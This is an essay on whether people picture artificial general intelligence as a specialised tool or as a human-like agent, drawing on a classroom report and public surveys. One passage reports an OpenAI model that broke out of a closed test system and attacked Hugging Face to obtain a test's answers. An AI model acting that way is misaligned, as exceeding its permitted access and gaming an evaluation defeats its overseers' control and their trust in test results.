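# Why people plan for artificial general intelligence as if it were a specialised tool

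## What it means to treat a general system as a specialised tool

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Narrow AI, the older and more familiar kind, works in one limited domain, such as chess or speech recognition. Many people seem to imagine AGI as a more polished narrow system that does a fixed job, waits for a command and gets slightly better each year. This picture, the tool model, affects what they prepare for. A town council will budget for licences if it expects a better search engine, but it faces harder questions if it expects software that can do most of its clerks' work.

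Whether people really start from the tool model is disputed, and some of the evidence that they do comes from a 2026 classroom report. The dispute concerns non-experts, including the general public, students, and officials and economists with no training in AI. Officials and economists matter more than their numbers suggest because they write forecasts and plans that other people follow.

### Narrow, general-purpose and general

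The term AGI caught on partly because some researchers were dissatisfied with narrow systems. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, some researchers felt their field had narrowed to individual contests such as chess, where the program Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov. They wanted a term for the original goal of a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, found the term insulting to everyone else in the field. She points out that many of the narrow projects dismissed as frivolous, including game-playing, later advanced the whole field.

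*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and are "usable" wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently came up with the phrase a few years later, when a book needed a title. Goertzel, one of the book's editors, recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which seemed too controversial. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI", but philosophers used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds.

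Definitions of AGI have since multiplied. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president said he personally thought AGI had been reached, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia then announced that it had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which adds that no generally accepted test exists. By some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, as the science writer George Musser observed that month in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and by others the machines still lack essential faculties.

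The term "general-purpose AI" avoids this argument because people can use it without deciding whether a system amounts to AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The European Commission explains that the EU's AI Act similarly defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks.

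The two-way split between narrow and general AI still survives. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines narrow AI as a system with a single narrow function, then lists ChatGPT as an example alongside the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. It attributes this view to most experts and notes that some disagree. The example is hard to reconcile with the definition, since ChatGPT translates, writes code and gives advice. I think the problem is that, with only two categories, anything short of AGI has to be called narrow.

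In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind instead treat generality as a scale. They propose five levels above a null value and rate four systems on this scale. Those systems are now old, so the ratings only show what the levels mean.

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 Single speciality | One task, with no transfer even to close neighbours | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
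| G.2 Task domain mastery | A set of closely related tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 Multiple task domain mastery | Tasks in several domains that call on different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 Majority task domain mastery | Most domains of human cognitive work | None of the four |
| G.5 Fully general | Every human cognitive task in every domain | None of the four |

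Most definitions of AGI would fall around G.4 or G.5. A two-way split leaves out G.3. LessWrong's *Narrow AI*, a short reference entry on a forum where people discuss AI, makes the same point about language models, which it describes as fairly general because the domain of text is large, but not as general as a person. The top of the scale is an ideal because, as Goertzel remarks, every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

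Generality is also different from skill. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models were general, though barely articulate. Someone who hears that a new system is "more intelligent" therefore still doesn't know how many kinds of work it can do.

### What a mental model is

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Norman stresses that these pictures are usually incomplete and often technically wrong, and that people keep them because they work well enough. They also lack firm boundaries, so people carry habits from one device to another. Norman watched experienced users of pocket calculators press the "clear" key several times before each problem. They cleared all three types of calculator,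 although only one type needed it.

*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) is the best-known worked example. Kempton interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats and found that people used two theories of how they work. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a car's accelerator, so a higher setting makes the heat come faster. Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held the valve theory. This theory is technically wrong, but it leads people to turn the dial far up to warm a cold room quickly and then turn it down again, doing by hand what the thermostat would do for them.

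But people's behaviour is an uncertain guide to how they think a system works. One of Kempton's interviewees firmly believed in the valve theory, but sometimes left the dial at a moderate setting because turning it up high felt sinful. An observer would have concluded that he believed in the feedback theory. A later British study, *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, met the same difficulty when it followed radiator settings in 47 flats for a year. About half the households behaved as the feedback theory predicts, but another quarter hardly touched the controls, which reveals very little about what they believed. AURA Lab's *Mental models*, a university guide to the concept, warns that researchers have to infer these models from behaviour and from what people report, and that the answers shift with the task. This is a greater problem for AGI, because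 there are no controls that researchers can watch people use.

### Range, initiative and pace

The tool model consists of three assumptions about an advanced AI: it can do only a few kinds of task (range), it never chooses and pursues steps that nobody has specified (initiative), and such systems improve slowly (pace).

Everyday objects show that how many things a device can do is separate from whether it needs someone to operate it. A Swiss Army knife cuts, saws and opens bottles, but it is still a tool like a bread knife and stays in the drawer until somebody picks it up. A thermostat only controls temperature, but it keeps doing so while everyone is asleep.

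Generality and autonomy also vary separately in AI systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the two on different scales, with autonomy running from A.0, where a system depends entirely on the person directing it, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. The Waymo car scores low on generality (G.2) and high on autonomy (A.4). ChatGPT-3.5 has a broader range (G.3) but only partial autonomy (A.2), since it needed a person to start each task and check the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools has the same generality as ChatGPT-3.5 but is one level higher on autonomy (A.3), because it could carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. Part of that difference came from access to tools such as a browser, so a buyer can change a system's autonomy by changing what it is connected to.

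The law also recognises degrees of initiative. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act refers to AI systems with "varying levels of autonomy". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an "agent", the usual word for a system with a good deal of initiative. OpenAI's definition emphasises completing a task independently, while Anthropic's emphasises the system's control over its own process. Lassiter and Bent also describe a study in which users were unsure how far an agent would go once prompted, and some misjudged when they needed to take over. When *Artificial General Intelligence*, a brief FAQ for lay readers, contrasted improved chatbots with something like a new intelligent species, one commenter replied that agency lies on a spectrum and that the point where a tool becomes an agent is subjective. That point does seem subjective, but there is still a large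 practical difference between the two ends of the spectrum.

The pace of improvement is independent of both. A speech recogniser could improve enormously in a year and still be a speech recogniser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that general-purpose AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By late 2026, agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The report nonetheless holds that progress up to 2030 could plateau, continue at its recent rate or speed up dramatically.

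The assumptions also go wrong in different ways when applied to AGI. Limited range contradicts the term itself. Whether an AGI must act on its own initiative depends on the definition. Gubrud's "usable" systems could wait for orders, and *A Definition of AGI* requires only breadth and skill, but OpenAI's charter includes autonomy. A person who imagines an AGI that acts only on instruction has therefore not necessarily misunderstood the word. None of the definitions above covers the pace of improvement, so the assumption that it will be slow is a forecast that only events can refute.

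### A hospital writes a ten-year plan

Suppose a hospital board with no AI specialist on it asks for a ten-year plan for AGI. Its planners hold all three assumptions, so they plan as they would for a new scanner. They imagine one program that reads X-rays and another that calculates drug doses. The table shows their plan and what happens to each line when they give up one assumption and keep the other two.

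| | All three held | Range dropped | Initiative dropped | Pace dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Each department buys its own product for seven years | The board buys one system for the whole hospital | Same products, with new terms on permitted actions, records and liability | Short contracts with a right to leave |
| Staffing | A few radiology posts stay empty | Every desk job needs review, managers' included | Extra staff watch the system around the clock | Training places become the hard decision |
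| Supervision | A clinician signs off each result | Sign-off stays, with a qualified checker for each use | Limits, live monitoring and a stop control replace sign-off | Sign-off stays, with a fresh trial of each version |
| Review dates | Once, in year five | Year five | Year five, and after any incident | Every six months |

Ignoring a system's range affects purchasing and staffing most. A system that reads X-rays and also drafts discharge letters, codes bills and draws up rotas belongs to no single department, and one fault in it can affect all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that general-purpose agents may carry risks from one domain to another and behave unexpectedly in uses that nobody foresaw. Supervision is also harder. The system still waits for a request and a person still approves the answer, but a radiologist cannot vouch for a billing code, and staff will find uses that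 the planners assigned nobody to check.

If the dose calculator no longer waits to be asked, it becomes a controller that adjusts patients' drips overnight. It is still as narrow, but the planners lose their main safeguard because the drips change before a clinician can sign off. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that occasional review may be enough for a system with restricted autonomy, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. They also distinguish a medical AI that suggests diagnoses from one that administers treatment through connected devices by their efficacy, or power to change their surroundings. The overnight controller has gained both efficacy and autonomy. The hospital may also have to spend more on staff, at least at first.

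The pace of progress mainly affects the timing of the hospital's plans. The X-ray reader still does one job and still runs only when given an image, but a review in year five would examine a product several generations old, and a seven-year contract would tie the hospital to it. Trials have to be repeated because last year's error rates would no longer describe this year's version. Staffing is harder to adjust because a radiologist takes a decade or more to train, counting from the first day of medical school. The number of training places the hospital offers this year therefore depends on a guess about the X-ray readers of the late 2030s. More frequent reviews help the planners notice a wrong guess, but they cannot recover the training time already lost.

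A planner who gives up more than one assumption cannot simply add up the effects of each, because the effects can conflict. If the system can do a wider range of tasks, the hospital will probably need fewer people for clinical desk work. If it also acts more on its own initiative, the hospital will need people who can tell at three in the morning that it is making a mistake, and those are largely the same people. If the system also improves quickly, the hospital will have to decide whether to keep training them before it knows which effect will be larger.

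## The case that people start from a specialised tool

Some people who campaign about the dangers of AI think the public pictures the wrong kind of system. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an essay addressed to fellow campaigners, describes ordinary people who, if they have used AI at all, "mostly think it's all just chatbots" and probably know only the free version of ChatGPT. Insiders find it obvious that a developer can turn a chatbot into an agent, but according to the essay, almost nobody else does.

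Chatbot users have decent evidence for thinking of AI as a tool. The chatbot has never written to them first, and it does nothing between questions. This year's version may also seem much like last year's on the letters and homework they give it. When these users hear about AGI, it is natural for them to picture a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. If this is right, a few lectures and an afternoon with an AI agent shouldn't change that picture, because users will interpret both to fit it. A group of American undergraduates came close to testing this in 2026.

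### A class that had already used an agent

Their instructor, a political scientist who writes under the pseudonym dvd, published *How my students think about AI* in 2026. The students attended an urban public university with competitive admissions and a good local reputation, in a Democratic-leaning state. Few were in their final year, and most had rarely written code. The courses covered global politics, and AI took the slot at the end of the semester that might otherwise have gone to Ukraine or Iran.

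These students knew more about AI than most of the public. They had done readings and heard lectures on AI, its geopolitics and its risks, and had used chatbots since shortly after ChatGPT appeared. By the time of the discussions, all of them had nearly finished a project with Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary English.

Every student handed in written answers before class, and those who wanted to speak then joined a discussion. The instructor also drew on a day-long AI workshop for a student organisation, which attracted people who were already interested. dvd calls the published account a "synthetic consensus", meaning that it blends typical opinions and rarely says how many people held them.

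### Chatbots as a finished product

The students did not think AI had progressed quickly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could already do most of what they wanted from a chatbot, apart from images and video. Three years is a long time for a 19-year-old, and for roughly that long they had thought of chatbots as a mature technology that was useful, sometimes made things up, and would stay that way. They expected new versions to keep arriving with a lot of hype, like new iPhones. When readers expressed surprise, dvd clarified that the students thought AI had improved about as much as other technologies do in three years.

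In an earlier note in *dvd's shortform*, dvd wrote that GPT-4 had "maxed out their internal benchmarks". A student who got a good essay outline from AI in 2023 and another in 2026 cannot see an improvement that only shows on harder work. As students got older, they may also have given AI harder work without noticing.

Claude Code should have made the improvement visible, but the students had no idea how long their projects would have taken a programmer working by hand. Their gut reaction was "I never knew that building software was so easy". They took this as a fact about software and learned very little about AI.

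The instructor considered these intuitions plainly wrong and tried to correct them with history. An exercise with GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model from 2019, helped a bit. The students conceded that AI had improved since then, though they had been in middle school in 2019 and it felt long ago. The example of chess made things worse because, as they saw it, AI had become superhuman at chess a decade before they were born, and "this is all they've done with it since?"

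That is a reasonable question if Deep Blue and ChatGPT are early and late models of the same product, which took 25 years to go from beating the world chess champion to helping unreliably with homework. But most of the gain over that period was in the range of tasks AI could do, which the distinction between narrow and general AI is meant to show. The students accepted the distinction, in the instructor's words, because "the guy who grades the exam says so". They could presumably have defined both terms correctly and still judged progress as they had before.

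### Nothing happens until someone types

The students agreed most clearly that AI has no initiative. They thought even a bacterium has more. They said AI does what people tell it to do, and that ChatGPT does nothing before you press enter. Claude Code, they said, likewise builds what you ask for and has no projects of its own. They believed training cannot give a system wants, so it has no reason to scheme or to resist being switched off.

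The disagreement seems to have gone beyond the word "want". dvd asked about a system that merely acts as if it had goals, and about an agent prompted to go out and make the world a better place. The students replied that such an agent would work for a while and then check in, and that it would stop if anyone saw things going wrong and told it to. They accepted that an agent with so vague an instruction would have to choose its own steps, but they ruled out disobedience.

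So they believed that an AI does nothing until someone gives it an instruction, which fairly describes how most people use a chatbot. They also believed that someone can stop it, whatever it does after that. These beliefs are easy to confuse, but the second doesn't follow from the first, and a hospital or a bank would be relying on the second.

The summer class was told about an OpenAI model that, during a test of its hacking skills, broke out of a closed system and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's answers. None of the students had heard of the incident, and it did not impress them. OpenAI had told a model to do some hacking, they said, and "then it did some hacking. And?" Nobody had told the model to attack Hugging Face, so the case was a good example of a system taking steps that no one had specified, but the students thought the original instruction explained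 everything. The instructor admits to having spent little time on the case and perhaps explaining it badly, and guesses that the students would have been more bothered by a model that hacked its way to the answers of a physics exam.

If an AI has no aims, the blame for any harm it does must lie with the user or the manufacturer. A student whose files Claude Code had deleted would call it partly user error and partly a defective product. The class put chatbot conversations that had ended in suicide in the same category. They suspected that companies talked about "rogue" AI to escape liability, as if Ford had sold a car with faulty brakes and then complained about rogue cars. As dvd points out, this was a moral claim about who should answer for the damage, and it doesn't strictly depend on the tool model. A dog's owner, for example, is liable when it bites someone, even though the dog acts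 on its own initiative.

Much less of the account concerns the range of tasks that AI could do. The students discussed the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips ends up extracting the iron from people's blood. They answered that a highly capable system would have the common sense to know that nobody had asked for that, which credits AI with a broader understanding than a narrow program would have. Their fear that someone would put Google's Gemini in charge of a nuclear power plant that it did not know how to run was about its level of skill. Apart from the remark about chess, very little suggests that these students expected future AI to be limited to a few kinds of task, so the account supports the tool model mainly on initiative and pace.

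### What the students planned

The students wanted companies to pause the deployment of AI while society adjusted, whereas AI safety campaigners mostly want companies to stop training more powerful models. The students' pause would give aspiring translators time to find another career and new office workers time to learn skills that AI lacked. Training could continue in the meantime, and the students basically welcomed it, because they were afraid of incapable systems in critical jobs and more training would make those systems more reliable.

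How much sense a five-year pause on deployment makes depends on how quickly AI improves. If progress is slow, the pause ends with a modestly better version of today's chatbots. If it is fast, much stronger models are ready for release the day the pause ends, and the economy has had no practice with the versions in between. When dvd pressed them, the students were happy to stop training as well, but still because of their concern about jobs.

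Their career plans relied even more on slow progress. Many were confident that if AI took over the work of new lawyers, "experienced lawyer" would remain an open career for decades, and that the hard part would be getting there before the entry-level jobs disappeared. They also said that an economy with no junior lawyers would eventually run out of senior ones, which is a problem if AI stalls after it can replace junior lawyers but before it can replace senior ones. But a first-year student who plans to become an experienced lawyer is betting that AI will stall there, and won't find out whether it has for ten years or more. The hospital planners who train radiologists are making the same kind of bet.

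The students also had a plan for very powerful AI, if anyone ever built it. A few governments and large companies would control it, and careful people would write the prompts under procedures like those for nuclear weapons. Such procedures guard against malicious or sloppy users, but they offer less protection against an agent that does something harmful while carrying out a well-meant task. The students had already classed that case as a malfunction that someone could stop by switching the system off.

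### Slow progress, bold forecasts and no jobs

None of this calmed the students. At least a plurality agreed that AI would take the jobs they hoped for before they graduated. Many raised their hands when the instructor asked whether they would personally starve to death because of AI's effects on the economy. The workshop participants were more optimistic about their own prospects, since they expected to succeed like Mark Zuckerberg while their classmates fell into a permanent underclass.

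The students who expected mass unemployment from a technology they considered mature and mediocre did so because they thought employers were irrational. They thought corporate leaders always want to get rid of workers, and many believed a chief executive would pay twice as much for AI to do a task half as well. They expected products to get worse but stay just good enough to sell. Ordinary tools could cause mass unemployment if employers behaved this way, so the students' fear of it isn't evidence that they had stopped thinking of AI as a tool. A sizable minority had the same low opinion of AI but expected companies to discover that it couldn't replace anyone. Nearly all the students thought the AI boom was a bubble about to burst.

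Their forecasts are harder to reconcile with the rest. When dvd asked whether AI would be able to do a particular thing by a particular year, the students typically gave moderately aggressive predictions. They then denied that this was fast, or that it would have surprised a visitor from 2019. One reader of the shortform suggested that they might predict the same dates as their instructor but describe them differently, because three years feels like a long time to a student. If so, their belief in slow progress is partly a matter of vocabulary. But their plans suggest a real disagreement, since someone who took a string of aggressive forecasts seriously would hesitate to count on decades of safe work for senior lawyers. Perhaps the students answered each question separately and never considered what the answers implied together. The account gives no dates for the forecasts, so it is hard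 to tell.

### How far the account can be trusted

All of this comes from one instructor, who chose which opinions to combine and which remarks to quote. Everyone submitted written answers, but only volunteers spoke, and confident students may have influenced what others said. The account also doesn't show what the students believed at the start, because they had already done the readings and heard the lectures. The instructor warns that some of the students' framing probably came from the lectures, but their belief in slow progress did not, since the instructor had argued hard against it. That disagreement is probably sincere, because students have good reason to agree with the person who marks their work.

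Another teacher, who had taught undergraduates about AI at a state school that year, wrote in the comments about often meeting the view that AI has no desires of its own. The teacher had not noticed students believing either that AI was progressing rapidly or that it wasn't, though many found *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, hard to believe and rather like science fiction. Some of them also accepted the arguments that AI could wipe out humanity, which hardly anyone in dvd's classes seems to have done. A June 2026 graduate, who had mostly mixed with computer science students and people worried about AI, recognised the despair about jobs and the talk of a bubble. But the graduate was surprised by the claim that AI had not progressed rapidly, since people who use AI for difficult work notice when it gets better at it.

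The views a workshop encounters depend heavily on who attends. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 matched respondents was a 40–60% chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. This was in March 2026, the same spring in which dvd's students were dismissing that idea as a distraction. A workshop that draws on volunteers could find either view, depending on how it is advertised.

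### Evidence from other classrooms

An earlier survey suggests the opposite about the pace of AI progress. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) analysed valid answers from 273 students in April 2024. About 85% said the recent speed of AI progress had surprised them, and around 40% expected AI to be more capable than humans in almost all regards within 30 years. Computing students were overrepresented, which probably raised both figures. The two groups may also disagree less than they seem to, because someone could be astonished by ChatGPT and GPT-4, see no further change in the chatbot that helps with their essays, and conclude by 2026 that the major advances were over.

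The best evidence on range comes from younger students. Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, ran two workshops for 26 middle-school girls, only ten of whom had heard of ChatGPT. The girls judged whether five of its answers were correct. Three were wrong, and the girls accepted these as correct 59% of the time. Asked how ChatGPT had produced the answers, they most often said that it was "like an advanced Alexa" or like Google's search engine. One girl wondered why anybody would pay for it when Google was free. They also assumed it could do whatever a calculator can, and were shocked when it got a long multiplication wrong.

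These girls explained a general-purpose system by comparing it with several specialised tools at once. Solyst and colleagues call this a "pastiche" model, a mental model made of parts that may not be consistent with each other. A search engine looks up what other people have written, whereas a calculator works the answer out, so each comparison leads to different expectations. The task encouraged such comparisons because its questions were requests for facts, a list of papers, a sum and some technical help, which are jobs for Google and a calculator. During the workshops, the girls saw ChatGPT only in screenshots. Some of them later suggested that future AI might cure cancer, end world hunger and provide therapy. Their picture of today's product did not limit what they thought AI could become, which counts against the view that people imagine AGI by extending the tools they know.

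Engineering students fit the tool model even less closely. For *A Research Study on Student Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, Hingle and Johri (2023) asked 61 first- and second-year students in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT's release, what they thought of when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence" and what had influenced them most. Robots were a prominent theme, and most students credited films, television and other media for their ideas. Many did describe devices or programs for routine work, and one wrote of robots that are better than humans "in certain tasks", which suggest a limited range of abilities.

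The usual answer about initiative was the opposite of what dvd heard. Hingle and Johri report that most students imagined AI working with little or no human interaction once started, and only some described a machine under a person's control. An AI that needs no help "once started" could still be a tool, because a dishwasher also runs without help after someone presses the button. Other answers don't describe a tool, such as the one about man trying to play God by creating intelligent life. Hingle and Johri give no count for each theme, so we can't tell how many students held each picture.

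All of these studies asked about AI or ChatGPT, but the philosophy teacher Geoff Anders asked his students about AGI itself. *AGI threat persuasion study* (Anders, 2011) describes three sessions with each of two undergraduate classes, with surveys before and after. Anders was openly trying to persuade the students that an AGI would soon cause human extinction, and they moved towards expecting a larger and worse impact. In *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI*, an online discussion of the study, readers objected that he had no control group, presented one side and showed clips from *Terminator 2*. Anders replied that he had been testing a method of persuasion. The change in the students' answers is therefore weak evidence of what students assume when nobody is trying to persuade them.

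In one exercise, Anders had the students plan on behalf of an AGI whose goal was to become the best possible chess player. Judging by his reply, which readers quoted in the same discussion, their plans had the AGI study the rules and calculate moves. He pointed out that a thunderstorm could cut the power and end the project, and that humans who followed such a plan would starve to death. A backup generator would protect against a power cut, but somebody would have to agree to install it. The students had been told that the system was generally intelligent, yet they planned for a chess program and ignored everything outside the game. Of all the classroom evidence, this exercise comes closest to showing that people treat an AGI as a narrow tool, although a goal that consists entirely of chess encourages them to do so.

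## The case that people start from a human-like machine

Anders's students planned for a chess program, but the film clips he showed them were of a killer robot. According to a rival account, most people first picture advanced AI as something like that robot, an image they get from films and from the people they know, whereas specialists reason from existing narrow systems.

In the human-like model, an AI resembles a person, with a mind and aims of its own. This contradicts two assumptions of the tool model, because a film robot can do almost any task and acts without orders. The human-like model implies less about the pace of progress, since the robot has usually been built before the film starts.

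### Two audiences for one warning

The AI safety researcher Seth Herd makes this case in *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*. He believes campaigners have largely failed to get people who know about AI to imagine a powerful machine with goals. These people think of existing and earlier systems, so they see little to fear. The public instead thinks of AIs from fiction, which already have the goals and agency that worry safety researchers.

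Herd illustrates the split with a remark by Connor Leahy, who also campaigns about the dangers of AI. As Herd remembers it, people who work in AI scoff at the idea that AGI could destroy humanity, while ordinary people who hear that someone is building machines smarter than us often swear in surprise. Herd couldn't find the original remark and calls this a "vivid-but-possibly-flawed memory". In case it is wrong, Herd adds a personal observation that educated people often think of problems they have heard about in the news, such as deepfakes and bias, while people who have hardly thought about AI tend to go straight to science fiction.

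If that is right, the human-like model should be strongest among people who know least. dvd's students knew more than most, so their tool model doesn't count against Herd. But alarm at the phrase "machines smarter than us" is weaker evidence than it seems, because the phrase already compares the machine with a person. Someone can find it frightening without having pictured a robot beforehand.

Herd also gives reasons why chatbots frighten so few people. Chatbots don't think when nobody is using them, they seem to think only about the question they are asked, and it isn't obvious how easily developers can add agency. dvd's students said much the same. Herd, writing when OpenAI's o1 model was new, expected attitudes to change as quickly as they had over COVID once people encountered an AI with goals, agency and persistence. The students had encountered some of these traits in Claude Code and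 stayed calm, though Claude Code is not very persistent, since it stops when the project is finished.

### What people say in a two-hour interview

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how the public thinks about social issues, has looked for these pictures directly. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) is based on 25 interviews of about two hours each, held in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The interviewers asked open-ended questions about technology and AI, then turned to AI's use in policing, child welfare and health care. The sample was too small to be statistically representative, but FrameWorks researchers normally reported only patterns that appeared in a large majority of the interviews.

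Much in the interviews supported Herd's side. The interviewees kept returning to whether AI would replace people. They assumed that AI is always improving, and some concluded that robots would eventually surpass us and perhaps take over. Their assumption of constant improvement is nearly the opposite of what dvd's students believed about the pace of progress.

Yet when the interviewees thought of AI, they thought of Alexa and Fitbit more readily than of a robot takeover. They compared computers and phones to spoons and hammers. They also believed AI could handle only a set number of situations, which made it unfit to look after children or patients, since no two are alike. One said a robot carer was as unrealistic as "a dress made of water". So the same group expected AI to keep improving but doubted it could ever cope with an unfamiliar child. Many individuals also held conflicting models,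 although one usually shaped more of their reasoning.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on later research with 8,255 Americans, most of whom took part in online survey experiments. It describes four "cultural mindsets", or patterns of thought that people take for granted:

- AI as innovation: a helpful tool that makes daily life easier.
- AI as a consumer product: something that some people can afford and others can't.
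- Bad actors: AI is objective, so any harm is the fault of whoever misused it.
- AI versus humans: AI stands opposed to people and may replace them.

In the first three mindsets, AI is something people use or buy, and only the last resembles the human-like model. But we can't tell which mindset comes first by counting them. The institute stresses that everyone holds several mindsets, which sometimes compete, and that their relative strength is what matters.

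A pilot survey by FrameWorks Institute researchers came closer to capturing people's first thoughts by asking 250 people to define AI in their own words. The researchers found four themes in the answers. Two were AI as mimicking human intelligence and AI as a sentient, autonomous entity, and the other two were computation and human design. The researchers don't report how many answers fit each theme.

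People also seem to have given up the human-like picture easily. Some participants in the focus groups and interviews argued that AI thinks on its own and could one day take over, but they appeared reassured after reading that it finds patterns in data and has no consciousness. The institute wanted this result because it regards fears of a takeover as a distraction from biased systems already in use. If a sentence or two was enough to reassure the participants, they probably hadn't based much on the idea of a thinking machine, though they may just have been polite to the researchers.

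### Robots in Britain, humans in policy papers

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), an earlier British survey, gives the counts that the American pilot lacks. It analysed responses from 1,078 people, 622 of whom explained how they would describe AI to a friend. A quarter of these mentioned robots, while 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, which Cave and colleagues counted as a plausible definition. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, most often the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, though others may have got their idea from a film and forgotten where it came from. Robots were a common first answer, but most people did not mention them.

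The survey then gave everyone a definition of AI and presented eight predictions about it. The table shows the four that people recognised most.

| Prediction | Had heard it | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| We rely too much on machines, which replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 12% |
| Life gets easier because computers do more tasks for us | 53% | 48% | 5% |
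| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 16% |
| Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 42% | 7% |

The two predictions that people most often thought likely, easier lives and smarter weapons, both describe tools. But nearly twice as many people thought it likely as thought it unlikely that computers would become more powerful than us, a prediction that makes little sense for an ordinary tool.

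*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) found that policy documents compare AI with people more than researchers do. Of the 40 English-language documents it covered, from governments, companies and other organisations, 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the rest, 57% emphasised human thought or behaviour. In a survey of 86 AI researchers, about two-thirds preferred definitions based on reasoning correctly or achieving specified goals.

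This fits Herd's division between specialists and everyone else. Krafft and colleagues worry that human-like definitions direct regulators' attention to hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use, such as licence-plate readers. But a definition can compare AI with humans and still treat it as a tool. A committee of the British House of Commons, for example, defined AI as statistical tools and algorithms that help to "simulate elements of human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification".

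### What an early date for AGI means

People who expect AGI within a few years can hardly believe that AI improves slowly. Surveys have found such expectations since well before ChatGPT. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a 2019 Centre for the Governance of AI report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a survey of 2,000 Americans on when machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent saw a 54% chance of this by 2028. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the method of an earlier survey of AI researchers, the public's forecast reached even odds in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

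The researchers had been asked about a harder target, machines that beat all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained such a large gap, and pointed to a pilot survey in which another sample of Americans also gave early dates. But the pilot question was about a machine as intelligent as the average human, so the answers don't show what the public would have said about the harder target.

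The 54% may also be less meaningful than it seems. Elsewhere in the survey, people estimated the chances of 15 global disasters, and their answers implied that about eight would happen within ten years. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, another chapter of the report, suggests that people may have tended to choose the middle option, 40–60%, and warns against taking the figures literally. The 54% estimate for machine intelligence is also close to the middle, so it may have the same problem.

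More recent surveys have used the term AGI itself. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to artificial minds, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023 it put extra questions to 1,099 American adults. According to *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, their median forecast was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

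It's hard to see how AGI, in the usual sense, could arrive three years before human-level AI. The respondents probably took the term to mean something weaker, perhaps a chatbot that is good at many things. Their estimates for human-level AI and superintelligence were the same, perhaps because they expected the first to lead straight to the second, or because they didn't distinguish between them.

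The newest AIMS wave with published results dates from late 2024. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) write in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that Americans expect general intelligence, human-like AI, sentient AI and superintelligence within two to five years. In the nationally representative sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, and another 38% weren't sure. In a second sample, recruited through the online platform Prolific, 11% believed that it did. The Prolific sample was more educated and had much more experience with AI. The samples also differed in other ways, such as religion and politics, but the gap is in the direction Herd would predict.

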